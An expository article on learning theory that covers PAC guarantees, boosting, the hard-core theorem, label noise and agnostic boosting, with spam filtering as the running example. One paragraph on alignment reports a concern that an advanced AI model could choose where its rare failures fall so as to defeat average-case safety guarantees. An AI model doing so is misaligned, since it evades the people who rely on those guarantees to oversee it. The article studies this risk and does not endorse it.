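# Computational hardness of weak-to-strong learning and the case for average-case guarantees in machine learning

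## What a learning guarantee promises

Computational learning theory is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies which prediction problems an algorithm can learn from examples, and how many examples and how much computation it needs. Its theorems always come with conditions. Some specify whether the algorithm must be nearly perfect or only a little better than guessing. Others specify whether it must do well on every problem of a certain kind or only on typical ones. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, have begun to ask whether such guarantees could support a claim that a system is safe. The exact wording of the conditions matters a great deal for that purpose.

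In spam filtering, each email is a string x of n bits, and an unknown rule f, the *target*, labels it 1 (spam) or 0 (legitimate). The learner is an algorithm that receives past emails with their correct labels and must produce a filter h, its *hypothesis*, to label new emails. The theory usually assumes that f belongs to a known set of rules, the *concept class* C. One such class contains every rule that gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an email, and labels the email spam when the total passes a threshold. The *data distribution* D specifies how likely each email is to arrive, and the *error* of h is the probability that h and f disagree on an email drawn from D.

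An error rate means little without a *baseline*, the predictor that h has to beat. The *advantage* of h is its accuracy minus the baseline's. A coin flip is right half the time, so a spam filter with 75% accuracy has an advantage of 0.25 over a coin. But if four-fifths of the mail is legitimate, letting everything through is right 80% of the time, and the 75% filter has an advantage of -0.05 over that baseline. If a mailbox already has a filter with 95% accuracy and someone offers a replacement with 96%, the replacement has an advantage of 0.46 over a coin, but only its advantage of 0.01 over the existing filter is a reason to switch.

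### The PAC guarantee

The standard definition of successful learning goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, and now carries the name PAC, for "probably approximately correct". A learner PAC-learns the class C if the following holds:

> For every target f in C, every distribution D, and all ε and δ between 0 and 1, the learner has probability at least 1 − δ, over the sample of labelled examples, of outputting a hypothesis h whose error under D is at most ε.

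The number of examples may grow as n grows and as ε and δ shrink, but only moderately (polynomially, in a sense explained below).

"For every target" means that the learner must succeed whichever rule in C defines spam. "Every distribution" means that it must succeed on any mix of mail. The δ is the allowed probability of failure due to an unlucky sample, since the training emails might be too unrepresentative to learn from. The ε is the error that h may have even when the sample is good. Valiant's original version used a single number, also called h, for both allowances, with failure probability and error each at most 1/h. It also allowed mistakes in one direction only, so the learned filter might let some spam through but would never discard a legitimate email.

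In *VC Theory Overview*, Skalse (2023) notes two limits of the definition. It does not require h to equal f, even with unlimited data. It also assumes that D, though arbitrary, is the same in training and testing. If spammers change their habits after the filter is deployed, the guarantee no longer holds.

It may seem surprising that anything could satisfy a demand about every target and every distribution at once. For a finite set H of candidate filters the proof is short, and Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, set it out in full. Let the learner output any filter in H that agrees with all m training emails. Consider one bad filter, with error above ε. It agrees with f on a random email with probability below 1 − ε, and so on all m independent emails with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H|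 bad filters, so the chance that even one of them survives the whole sample is at most |H|·e^(−εm). That is no more than δ as soon as

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

No step of the argument depends on the choice of f or D, so the guarantee holds for every f and every D. If H is the set of all filters with a description of 1,000 bits, ln |H| is about 693, and about 70,000 emails are enough for an error of at most 1% with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. Reducing the chance of failure to one in a million takes only about 700 more emails, while reducing the error to 0.1% requires ten times as many.

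### Where a case can be worst or average

A *worst-case guarantee* holds for everything in a stated set. An *average-case guarantee* holds on average, or with high probability, when something is drawn at random from a stated distribution. Either kind can apply to the target, the distribution over examples, or the single input that arrives once the filter is in use. PAC learning gives a worst-case guarantee over targets and distributions but an average-case guarantee over inputs, so the common description of it as a worst-case theory is only partly right.

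*On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2021) describes PAC learning as making two worst-case requirements, one about targets and one about example distributions. But the PAC guarantee only limits the average error over inputs. An email filter with 1% error that handles 10,000 emails a day makes about 100 mistakes a day, and the guarantee doesn't specify which emails those are. They could be scattered at random, or they could be every message from one hospital that sends 1% of the mail.

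A worst-case guarantee over inputs would require h(x) = f(x) for every x, and in general no sample of reasonable size can ensure this. Suppose two rules in C differ on only one email, which turns up once in a billion. Seventy thousand training emails will almost certainly not include it, so the learner cannot tell which rule is the target. The PAC definition allows this because a mistake on that email adds only a billionth to the error. An attacker who discovers the email could send it every day, but the guarantee would not apply because the mail would no longer follow D.

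We can also drop the requirement that the learner succeed on every target. Neural networks can express an enormous range of functions, so their PAC bounds require far more data than the networks need in practice. The bounds are correct, because for some artificial target the network would need that much data. Such targets hardly ever come up, so Skalse proposes assuming a probability distribution over the targets in C and requiring success with high probability under it. Complexity theorists have had a definition of this type, which Goldberg and colleagues call *heuristic learning*, since 1993. The target is drawn at random from one distribution and the emails from another, and the learner's score is its overall probability of labelling a fresh email correctly.

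Very different learners can get the same score of that sort. A learner could score 51% by being right 51% of the time on every target, or by learning 2% of the targets perfectly and flipping a coin on the other 98%. The second kind of learner is useless to someone whose own spam rule is among the 98%.

Researchers usually relax the requirement on the distribution over examples by fixing one distribution in advance, such as the uniform distribution, or by allowing only those that an efficient program could generate. A learner may then succeed on the distributions it was designed for and fail on the rest. Hirahara and Nanashima point out that relaxing the requirement on either targets or distributions can make learning possible from weaker assumptions than full PAC learning seems to need.

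For alignment, the main weakness of a learning guarantee is that it averages over inputs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues in *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, that safety arguments about average behaviour give no high assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states. The problem may arise even without an outside attacker. A theorem that some training method produces an honest system would usually show that the system is honest in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. Standard theory assumes the remaining failures occur at random according to the data distribution, but AISI's alignment team worries that a sufficiently advanced model could control where they occur. An error rate of one in ten thousand is excellent for a spam filter, but if a system takes thousands of consequential actions a day, the harm can depend heavily on which action goes wrong.

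### Enough data and enough time

The bound on m is a number of emails. It doesn't provide a way to find a filter that agrees with all of them, and trying all 2^1000 candidates would take far too long. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. With n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n has thirty-one digits. Valiant's original definition of learnability included this requirement.

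Neither data nor time is an obstacle to learning the word-weight filters. Finding weights that fit a set of labelled emails is a linear programming problem, which computers solve in polynomial time. Learning takes more time if an email counts as spam only when it passes two different weighted tests, which geometrically is an intersection of two halfspaces. A polynomial number of emails is still enough by the bound above. Goldberg and colleagues note that there are only 2^(O(n²)) distinct threshold rules on n-bit inputs, so the logarithm of the number of pairs grows no faster than n². But when an email is legitimate, we can't tell from its label which of the two tests it failed, and this makes fitting the rules harder. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gave the first algorithm for this problem, under arbitrary distributions, whose running time has an exponent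 that grows more slowly than n. The exponent is still roughly √n, up to logarithmic factors, so the running time is far from polynomial.

A fast algorithm may exist even if nobody has found one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) constructs classes where the tradeoff between data and time is provable, given a standard assumption. For example, each rule in a class can have a logic puzzle built into it. Some inputs contain the puzzle and a position i, and the label of such an input is the i-th bit of a redundant encoding of the puzzle's solution. All other inputs have the label 0. A learner with unlimited time needs only one informative example, because it can read off the puzzle, solve it by brute force and know the whole rule. A fast learner cannot solve the puzzle, but with on the order of n examples it can read most of the solution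 from the labels.

P is the set of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the set whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. The standard assumption, which almost everyone believes, is that P ≠ NP. If so, Blanc and colleagues' construction yields a class that can be learned in linear time from O(n) examples. A constant number of examples is enough in principle, but no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class from only O(log n).

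A *conditional hardness* result shows that no efficient algorithm exists if a particular problem is hard. Nearly all hardness results about learning are conditional. As Blanc and colleagues recount, Pitt and Valiant observed in 1988 that if fast randomized algorithms could solve everything in NP, then almost every commonly studied class would be efficiently learnable. An unconditional proof that one of these classes is hard to learn would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, which is why hardness results usually rest on an assumption.

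The condition is most often cryptographic, and the basic object is the *one-way function*. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) defines this as a function that is easy to compute, but for which no efficient algorithm, given the output on a random input, can find any input that produces it, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is the familiar candidate, since computing the product is quick but recovering the primes appears to be very hard. The existence of one-way functions is an unproven conjecture, stronger than P ≠ NP. NP problems might be hard only on a few contrived instances, whereas cryptography needs average-case hardness, which means a one-way function must be hard to invert on typical instances.

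Valiant saw at once that if an attacker cannot work out even an approximation to an encryption function from many messages and their encodings, then no efficient learner can learn that function. Goldberg and colleagues state the modern form, that if secure cryptography exists, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a small average advantage across all rules that polynomial-size circuits (networks of logic gates) can compute. They add that this does not contradict the success of machine learning in practice, because nobody has shown that the algorithms in use meet so broad a guarantee. The targets that people care about are presumably much easier to learn than encryption functions, although it is difficult to say precisely what makes them easier.

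### Two meanings of "weak-to-strong"

The phrase "weak-to-strong" has an older use, about algorithms, and a newer one that is less similar than the shared wording suggests. In the older use, a *weak learner* is guaranteed only a small advantage over the baseline. *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (2023) defines it as a learner whose hypothesis labels a new example correctly with probability at least 1/2 + γ. A *strong learner* reaches any desired accuracy, given enough data and time. Kearns and Valiant asked in the late 1980s whether a weak learner can always be turned into a strong one, which *Boosting, Voting Classifiers and Randomized Sample Compression Schemes* (2024) calls "weak-to-strong learning". *Boosting* does this by combining many weak predictors into one accurate predictor.

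The newer use comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models under the supervision of weaker ones, as an analogy for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines *weak-to-strong generalization* as the student outperforming the teacher whose labels it learned from. Here the weakness lies in the labels, many of which may be wrong, and the student may be highly capable before training begins. With spam, this would mean training a large modern model on the verdicts of the old 95% filter and hoping that its accuracy exceeds 95%. Boosting, in its basic form, by contrast starts from correctly labelled mail and a supply of crude filters, each barely better than random guessing.

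## How boosting turns a small advantage into high accuracy

Kearns and Valiant asked whether weak learners can be turned into strong ones. The two differ only in the accuracy required. Like an efficient PAC learner, a weak learner must succeed on every target and every distribution, but its error may be as high as 1/2 − γ. The advantage γ may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over a polynomial in n. A class is *weakly learnable* if it has a weak learner and *strongly learnable* if it has an efficient PAC learner.

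In a class project, *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, Kearns (1988) observed that whether weak learnability implies strong learnability is a question about computation. Given exponential time, any class that is weakly learnable from polynomially many examples is also strongly learnable from polynomially many. The open problem was whether a fast weak learner always yields a fast strong one.

Kearns found a case where the obvious method, a majority vote over many runs of the weak learner on the same mail, fails. Each email has five bits, and the target calls it spam if the first bit is 1. The weak learner starts with a rule that requires all five bits to be 1. Whenever it sees a spam email with a 0 somewhere, it drops the requirement on that bit, and it stops once the rule catches slightly more than half of the spam. Suppose 51% of the spam is the string 10111 and only 1% is 11110. Almost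 every run stops before it has seen 11110, so almost every rule still requires the fifth bit to be 1 and gets 11110 wrong. The majority vote therefore gets it wrong too.

Kearns also showed that an advantage on some distributions may be impossible to amplify. One example is a class whose labels are cryptographically hard to predict except on two special inputs, one always positive and one always negative. If the special inputs always make up 1% of the data, a learner can answer those correctly, guess at random on everything else and be right 50.5% of the time. Even 51% accuracy would require beating chance on the other 99%, which would contradict a standard cryptographic assumption. Any proof that weak learning implies strong learning therefore has to use the weak learner's success on *every* distribution.

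### Schapire's three predictors

Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that the two notions are equivalent. The proof runs the weak learner on distributions chosen to expose its earlier mistakes:

1. Train h₁ on the original distribution D.
2. Flip a fair coin before each new example. On heads, wait for an example that h₁ labels correctly, and on tails, wait for one that it gets wrong. Train h₂ on the resulting distribution D₂, where h₁ is no better than a coin flip.
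3. Train h₃ only on examples where h₁ and h₂ disagree.
4. Output the majority vote of the three.

Suppose each predictor has error e on the distribution it was trained on. Let u be the probability that h₂ is wrong when h₁ is wrong, and v the probability that h₂ is wrong when h₁ is right. D₂ gives these two cases equal weight, so u + v = 2e. Under D, the vote fails if h₁ and h₂ are both wrong, which has probability eu, or if they disagree and h₃ is wrong. They disagree with probability e(1 − u) + (1 − e)v, and h₃ is wrong in a fraction e of those cases. The total error is

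eu + e[e(1 − u) + (1 − e)v].

Substituting v = 2e − u cancels u and leaves 3e² − 2e³. A majority vote of three predictors with independent mistakes would have exactly the same error. The filtering achieves this error without assuming independence.

An error of 0.40 falls only to 0.352. But the procedure that achieves this also works on every distribution, so it can replace the weak learner in the same construction. Repeating this five more times gives errors of about 0.284, 0.197, 0.101, 0.028 and 0.0024. The six levels together need up to 3⁶ = 729 weak predictors. Schapire shows that the number of levels grows only like log(1/γ) + log log(1/ε), since the error roughly squares at each level once it is small. Filtering could be slow if h₁ were almost never wrong, because the learner would wait a long time for a mistake, but h₁ would then already be good enough to output.

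The theorem also implies that if no efficient algorithm can learn a class to 99.9% accuracy, then none can guarantee even a slight advantage over random guessing on that class under every distribution.

### AdaBoost

*Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority* (Freund, 1990) replaced the tree of votes with a single majority vote that combines the smallest possible number of weak predictors. That method needs to know γ in advance, but AdaBoost, the classic boosting algorithm, does not. AdaBoost gives a weight to each example in a fixed sample of m labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail.

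1. Start with every weight equal to 1/m.
2. In round t, give the weighted sample to the weak learner, which returns a predictor hₜ. Let εₜ be the total weight of the examples that hₜ gets wrong, and write εₜ = 1/2 − γₜ.
3. Give hₜ a voting weight αₜ = ½ ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ), so that better predictors count for more.
4. Multiply the weight of each example that hₜ got wrong by e^(αₜ) and the weight of each one it got right by e^(−αₜ). Then divide all the weights by their sum, Zₜ, so that they again add up to 1.
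5. After T rounds, compute F(x) = α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x) and label x by the sign of F(x).

With εₜ = 0.4, step 4 multiplies the weights of the examples the predictor got wrong by about 1.22 and divides the other weights by the same number. The two groups then have equal total weight. That predictor has no advantage on the new weights, so the weak learner has to find a different one.

The bound on training error follows from keeping track of the weights. The sum in step 4 is

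Zₜ = εₜe^(αₜ) + (1 − εₜ)e^(−αₜ) = 2√(εₜ(1 − εₜ)) = √(1 − 4γₜ²) ≤ e^(−2γₜ²).

After T rounds, example i has weight (1/m)·e^(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) divided by the product of all the Zₜ. The weights add up to 1, so the average of e^(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) over the sample equals that product. If the final vote gets example i wrong, yᵢF(xᵢ) is at most 0 and the example contributes at least 1 to the sum being averaged. The fraction of training examples that the vote gets wrong is therefore at most Z₁Z₂…Z_T, and if every γₜ is at least γ,

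training error ≤ e^(−2γ²T).

With 1,000 emails, a single mistake would make the training error 0.001, so any bound below 0.001 means there are no mistakes. If the advantage γ is 0.1, the bound e^(−0.02T) falls below 0.001 once T exceeds 345.4, so 346 rounds are enough to fit all 1,000 emails. A million emails would take 691 rounds. Halving the advantage to 0.05 raises the number of rounds for 1,000 emails to 1,382.

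Fitting the sample is not the same as predicting new mail. How much data that takes depends on the *VC dimension* d of the weak learner's rules, the size of the largest set of emails that those rules can label in every possible way. Larsen and Ritzert (2022), in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, settled the question up to a constant factor. Their algorithm reaches error ε with probability 1 − δ from a number of examples proportional to

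d/(εγ²) + ln(1/δ)/ε.

The best known bound for AdaBoost was two logarithmic factors larger than the bound for Larsen and Ritzert's algorithm, which runs a variant of AdaBoost on many overlapping parts of the sample and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Larsen and Ritzert also construct classes for which no method can do better, even with unlimited time and full knowledge of the class and the distribution. On these classes, halving the advantage roughly quadruples the data required.

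### What the premise requires

The bound of 346 rounds assumes that the weak learner finds a rule with an advantage of 0.1 in every round, even as the weights shift towards emails that earlier rules got wrong. A filter that is right on 60% of ordinary mail doesn't guarantee this, because boosting requires some rule to have an advantage under *every* reweighting of the data.

This is a strong condition, as a result from game theory shows. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, made the connection. Imagine two players and a finite set of base rules that contains the opposite of each of its members. One player chooses an email i and the other chooses a rule hⱼ. The second player wins 1 point if the rule labels the email correctly and loses 1 point if it doesn't. Either player may choose at random. A random choice of email is a set of weights p on the data,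 and a random choice of rule is a set of voting weights q. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that, if both play as well as possible, it makes no difference who has to reveal their random strategy first:

min over p of max over j of Σᵢ pᵢyᵢhⱼ(xᵢ) = max over q of min over i of yᵢΣⱼ qⱼhⱼ(xᵢ).

The sum on the left is the weighted accuracy of hⱼ minus its weighted error, which is twice its advantage. The left side is at least 2γ exactly when, for every reweighting, some rule has an advantage of at least γ. The sum on the right is the share of voting weight that is correct on an email minus the share that is wrong, called the *margin*. The right side is at least 2γ exactly when one weighted vote has a margin of at least 2γ on every email. Since the two sides are equal, these conditions are equivalent.

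If a vote has margin 2γ on every email, its average margin under any weights p is also at least 2γ, so some rule in the vote must do at least as well as that average. The minimax theorem gives the converse. With γ = 0.1, the premise therefore means that some voting weights put at least 60% of the vote on the correct answer for every email. At least on the sample, the target must already be a weighted vote of the base rules with margin at least 2γ. Boosting can find such a vote when the weak learner can find the advantages efficiently, which is not true of every class.

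Shalev-Shwartz and Singer (2010), in *On the equivalence of weak learnability and linear separability*, call the premise unrealistic because it is so sensitive to label errors. Suppose an email appears twice in the sample, once marked spam and once marked legitimate. With half the weight on each copy, every rule has an advantage of exactly zero, however well it classifies the other emails.

The premise can still be useful in difficult problems because the advantage may be tiny. Alman and colleagues used boosting to get their algorithm for learning intersections of two halfspaces. In any sample, their weak learner finds a region where one of the two tests gives the same answer on nearly every point. If that answer is fail, the label in the region is almost always negative. If it is pass, only the other test matters, and linear programming can learn it. Outside the region, the weak learner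 predicts the more common label. The region may contain only about a 2^(−√n) fraction of the points, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and the advantage is correspondingly small. But the method works on every sample, so boosting can amplify the advantage in time polynomial in its inverse.

### When the premise fails

If boosting's premise fails, then under some reweighting of the examples, no available rule is noticeably better than a coin flip. The weight might be concentrated on two contradictory emails, in which case the failure would be of little interest. But Impagliazzo's 1995 hard-core theorem shows that if a function is even mildly hard to compute, the difficulty is spread over a sizeable set of inputs.

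Suppose every circuit with at most s gates disagrees with a function f on at least 1% of inputs. The theorem states that there is a fixed set H, containing a constant fraction of all inputs, on which no circuit with at most about γ²s gates agrees with f more than a fraction 1/2 + γ of the time. The same H works for every circuit of that size, even though different circuits may fail on different inputs. When γ is small, these circuits can do little better than random guessing on H, although the values of f there are fixed.

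The proof uses boosting to derive a contradiction, as Klivans and Servedio observed. If there were no such H, every large set of inputs would have a small circuit with advantage γ on it. A booster could combine about 1/γ² of these circuits into one of size s that is right on 99% of inputs, which contradicts the assumption about f. The booster must be *smooth*, meaning that it never gives any example too much weight. AdaBoost is not, because it may put nearly all the weight on a few inputs, and the circuits are guaranteed to exist only for large sets.

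With γ = 0.01, the theorem protects H only against circuits about 10,000 times smaller than s. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024), in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting*, proved that this loss in size is unavoidable. A simple model of their argument uses the majority function on k bits and defines a predictor's size as the number of bits it reads. A predictor that reads only half of the bits agrees with the majority on less than 80% of inputs. But on any set containing a constant fraction of the inputs, some single bit predicts the majority with an advantage of about 1/√k. The size therefore drops from about k bits to one, which matches the theorem's loss factor of γ² when γ = 1/√k. The proof for circuits replaces each bit with a function that is itself hard to compute.

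Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues also measured how much extra data smooth boosting needs. With a smooth booster, the weak learner has to succeed only on distributions that are not too concentrated. They constructed classes where such a weak learner needs m examples but reaching 99% accuracy under the uniform distribution takes about m/γ², up to logarithmic factors. If the weak learner succeeds on every distribution, m/γ examples are enough, given unlimited computing time. For γ = 0.01, the two figures are about 10,000m and 100m, ignoring constants. The known efficient boosters need 1/γ² times as much data as the weak learner in both settings, and it is an open question whether an efficient algorithm can achieve 1/γ in the second. These results do not conflict with Larsen and Ritzert's optimal bound, which is stated in terms of the VC dimension of the weak learner's rules rather than m.

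### Randomly flipped labels

The mildest model of mistakes in real labels is random classification noise, which flips each label independently with some probability η below 1/2. The class still contains a rule that gives the correct labels, whereas in agnostic learning it may not. Researchers noticed early that AdaBoost does poorly on noisy data. The usual explanation was that its exponential weighting keeps increasing the weight of a mislabeled email until much of the training goes toward fitting the mistake.

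AdaBoost in effect chooses voting weights to make the average of e^(−yF(x)) small. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) proves that replacing this exponential with another convex function, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards, is not enough to withstand random label noise. The result covers LogitBoost and MadaBoost, which seemed likely to help because their functions of yF(x) grow more slowly for misclassified examples.

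The counterexample has four points in the plane, all with the correct label +1. One is at (1, 0), two are at (c, −c) and one is at (c, 5c), where c is a small positive number. The base rules are the two coordinates, and the first coordinate alone classifies every point correctly. When labels are flipped at rate η, the flipped copies of (1, 0) incur a large penalty because a vote that relies on the first coordinate is very confident about that point. The algorithm can reduce the penalty by shifting weight to the second coordinate. The point (c, 5c) strongly increases this shift, which puts the two points at (c, −c) on the wrong side. For any η above zero and any convex function satisfying mild conditions, some choice of c makes the booster misclassify exactly those two points, so its accuracy is 50%. Stopping early doesn't help, and limiting the total voting weight still leaves the error arbitrarily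 close to one half.

Boosting can still work on noisy data despite this result. Long and Servedio point to earlier boosters that build a branching program, in which each weak predictor's answer determines which predictor sees the example next. These boosters tolerate any noise rate below 1/2 and learn the four points perfectly. Another option is to use a non-convex penalty that levels off for badly misclassified examples. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) takes this approach, and its booster was much more robust than AdaBoost and LogitBoost in experiments on a problem Long and Servedio had suggested.

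A booster can also tolerate label noise if it keeps the convex function but changes the form of the final predictor. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) attributes the failure to the restriction to weighted votes of the base rules over the whole space. Its convex booster fails on Long and Servedio's data when it learns such a vote, but finds the best possible predictor at any noise level when it builds a decision tree. A tree can put each location in a separate leaf, where most of the labels are still correct. The analysis of this example assumes that the training data cover the whole domain, so it doesn't address how well the trees predict new points.

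Capping each example's weight helps when there are few errors compared with the margin. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer set the cap at 1/k. They show that if all but ν examples can be separated with margin θ, a k of at least 2ν(1 + θ)/θ gives a vote with margin at least θ/2 on all but k examples. For 1,000 emails with five bad labels and θ = 0.2, k can be 60, so the guarantee covers at least 940 emails. With θ = 0.01, k must be at least 1,010, so the guarantee covers none. Long and Servedio choose the noise rate first and can then make the margin as small as they need.

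Standard decision-tree algorithms provably tolerate much worse noise. *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) considers an adversary who sees the sample and replaces a fraction η of it with arbitrary examples. The algorithms still reach error ε if η is at most a constant times εγ, and this limit is nearly the best possible for them. The guarantee also assumes less than usual, since the splitting rules need an advantage only on the groups of examples that a tree's splits can create, after each group is rebalanced between positive and negative labels. However, the guarantee allows the tree to grow exponentially in 1/(γ²ε²), and even without noise some targets require a tree exponential in 1/γ², whereas AdaBoost's number of rounds grows only in proportion to 1/γ².

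## Beating a baseline when no rule fits the data exactly

Classic boosting assumes that the weak learner can find an advantage under every reweighting of the data, and one email with two contradictory labels breaks that assumption. Real mailboxes contain many such emails because people disagree about newsletters, and there may be no word-weight filter that matches anyone's idea of spam. *Agnostic learning* allows any joint distribution of emails and labels, and only requires the learner to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class C. If the best word-weight filter is right on 90% of the mail, the learner must come close to 90%, and 99% may be impossible.

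Most of the theory measures success by *correlation*. If spam is labeled +1 and legitimate mail −1, the correlation of a predictor h is the average of label × h(x). When h outputs only +1 or −1, this equals its accuracy minus its error rate, which is twice its advantage over a coin flip, so a filter with 55% accuracy has a correlation of 0.10. Predictors may also output values between −1 and +1.

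### A guarantee conditional on an advantage

*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) defines a weak agnostic learner by two numbers, α and β, with α ≥ β > 0. The distribution of emails is fixed, but the labels can be anything, including random noise.

An (α, β)-weak agnostic learner for C is an algorithm that, whenever some rule in C has correlation at least α with the labels, outputs a predictor whose correlation with the labels is at least β, with probability at least 0.99.

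When α = 0.1 and β = 0.02, the learner must output a predictor that is right on at least 51% of the mail if some rule in C is right on 55%. If the best rule is right on only 54%, the learner may output anything.

This is about the simplest form a guarantee conditional on an advantage can take, because the condition concerns only the class and the data, and the conclusion is a number that anyone can estimate on fresh emails. The definition also separates whether an advantage exists from whether the learner can find it. If no rule in C has an advantage, a learner that finds nothing still satisfies the definition. If the output's correlation is below β, then no rule in C reaches α, barring the 1% chance of an unlucky run.

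A learner becomes more powerful as α falls and β rises. At α = 1, it only has to succeed when some rule in C fits the labels perfectly, as in classic boosting.

### Agnostic boosting

Ben-David, Long and Mansour first studied boosting without a perfect rule in 2001. Feldman (2009) recounts in *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* that their weak learner had an error at most a fixed amount s above that of the best rule, on every distribution. If the best rule has error Δ, Feldman's booster turns such a learner into a predictor with error close to Δ/(1 − 2s), which is optimal. With Δ = 5% and s = 20%, the weak learner's error can be as high as 25%, and the boosted predictor's is about 8.3%. But with Δ = 40% and the same s, the weak learner's error can be as high as 60%, which is worse than a coin flip.

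Kalai, Mansour and Verbin used the conditional definition instead. They showed how to boost an (α, β)-weak agnostic learner until its correlation is within α + ε of the best rule's, for any ε > 0, in time polynomial in 1/β and 1/ε. If α = 0.1 and the best rule is right on 90% of the mail, the boosted predictor is right on about 85%. The value of β affects only the number of rounds. If weak agnostic learners exist for every positive α, boosting can therefore come as close as desired to the best rule. Casacuberta and colleagues proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that boosting cannot lower α itself in general.

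The booster of Kalai, Mansour and Verbin reweights the emails, as AdaBoost does, so its weak learner has to work on every distribution of emails. Feldman's booster keeps the distribution fixed and changes the labels. This is consistent with Kearns's example of two special inputs, where nothing can amplify the learner's advantage, because a weak agnostic learner must succeed under every labelling of the same emails. Kearns's learner doesn't meet that requirement. If coin flips decide the labels on the two special inputs, a rule that fits the rest of the data still correlates strongly with the labels, but the learner can't find it.

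Recent work has mostly been about how much data agnostic boosting needs. The usual definition now requires the weak learner's correlation to be at least γ times that of the best rule, minus a small allowance ε₀. da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2026), in *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time*, compare the sample sizes needed to come within ε of the best rule. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the complexity of the rules, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 give these figures:

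| Method | Examples needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Kanade (2009) | 10¹² | polynomial |
| Ghai and Singh (2024) | 10⁹ | polynomial |
| Ghai and Singh (2025) | 10⁶ labelled, 10⁹ unlabelled | polynomial |
| da Cunha and colleagues (2025) | 10⁶ | exponential in the sample size |
| da Cunha and colleagues (2026) | 10⁶ | polynomial in the sample size, other parameters fixed |

A million examples is essentially the minimum, since on some classes every method needs on the order of 1/(γε)² examples, up to logarithmic factors. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2025) gives the exponential method, which runs a version of AdaBoost on every possible labelling of the sample. One of these labellings is the one the best rule in C would produce, but the method can't tell in advance which. Classic boosting works on that labelling because some rule fits it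 perfectly, and the method then tests all the candidate predictors on fresh data to pick a good one. Any weak learner with γ > ε₀ is good enough for this, whereas the efficient methods need ε₀ to shrink along with ε.

The 2026 algorithm avoids the exponential search, but it may call the weak learner about n^(m₀+3) times, where n is the sample size and m₀ is the number of examples the weak learner uses. With a million examples and m₀ = 20, that is about 10¹³⁸ calls. Methods fast enough to use in practice still need more data than the theoretical minimum.

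### Improving an existing predictor

The relabelling idea also works when the baseline is a filter already in use. Write labels as y = 1 for spam and y = 0 for legitimate mail, and let b(x) be the filter's score for email x, between 0 and 1. The *residual* y − b(x) is what the filter got wrong. Suppose some rule c, with values between −1 and +1, is correlated with the residual:

E[(y − b)c] ≥ α.

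Replace b with b + αc. The new squared error is

E[(y − b − αc)²] = E[(y − b)²] − 2αE[(y − b)c] + α²E[c²].

The middle term lowers the error by at least 2α². The last term adds at most α², because c² is at most 1. The squared error therefore falls by at least α². If some scores lie outside the range from 0 to 1, moving them to the nearest end of the range cannot increase the error.

If b gives every email a score of 1/2, its squared error is 0.25. With α = 0.05, each improvement reduces the squared error by at least 0.0025, and the error can't go below zero, so there can be at most 100 improvements. Noise in the labels lowers this limit. If even an ideal filter can predict each email's label with only 90% accuracy, no predictor can have a squared error below 0.09, so there can be at most 64 improvements.

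A filter that outputs only 0 or 1 and is right 95% of the time has a squared error of 0.05, so it allows at most 20 improvements of this size. The first improvement changes no verdicts, because it moves each score by at most 0.05 and the filter calls an email spam only when its score is above 1/2. Reversing a verdict takes at least ten steps in the same direction. Lowering the squared error therefore improves the scores, but it doesn't guarantee better accuracy than the old filter.

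The two measures do agree when the baseline is the constant score of 1/2. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that if b's squared error is 0.25 − g, then 2b − 1 has a correlation of at least 2g with the labels. For example, reducing the squared error from 0.25 to 0.20 gives a correlation of at least 0.10. A filter that labels each email as spam with probability b(x) is then at least 55% accurate.

The derivation leaves open how to find c. Each search for c is a weak agnostic learning problem. To see why, we can give each email a new label, which is +1 with probability (1 + y − b(x))/2 and −1 otherwise. The average new label of an email is then its residual, so a rule's correlation with the new labels is E[(y − b)c]. A spam email that the filter scored 0.9 gets the label +1 with probability 0.55, which is almost a coin flip. One that it scored 0.1 gets +1 with probability 0.95. The new labels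 therefore carry a stronger signal where the filter was more wrong.

An (α, β)-weak agnostic learner run on these labels finds a predictor h with E[(y − b)h] ≥ β whenever some rule in C reaches α. Replacing b with b + βh lowers the squared error by at least β². Starting from a score of 1/2 everywhere, this takes at most 0.25/β² improvements, or 625 for β = 0.02. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proves a similar equivalence between weak agnostic learning and auditing a classifier for subgroups it treats unfairly. Because weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, so are these audits, though heuristics often succeed on real data.

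### When the search finds nothing

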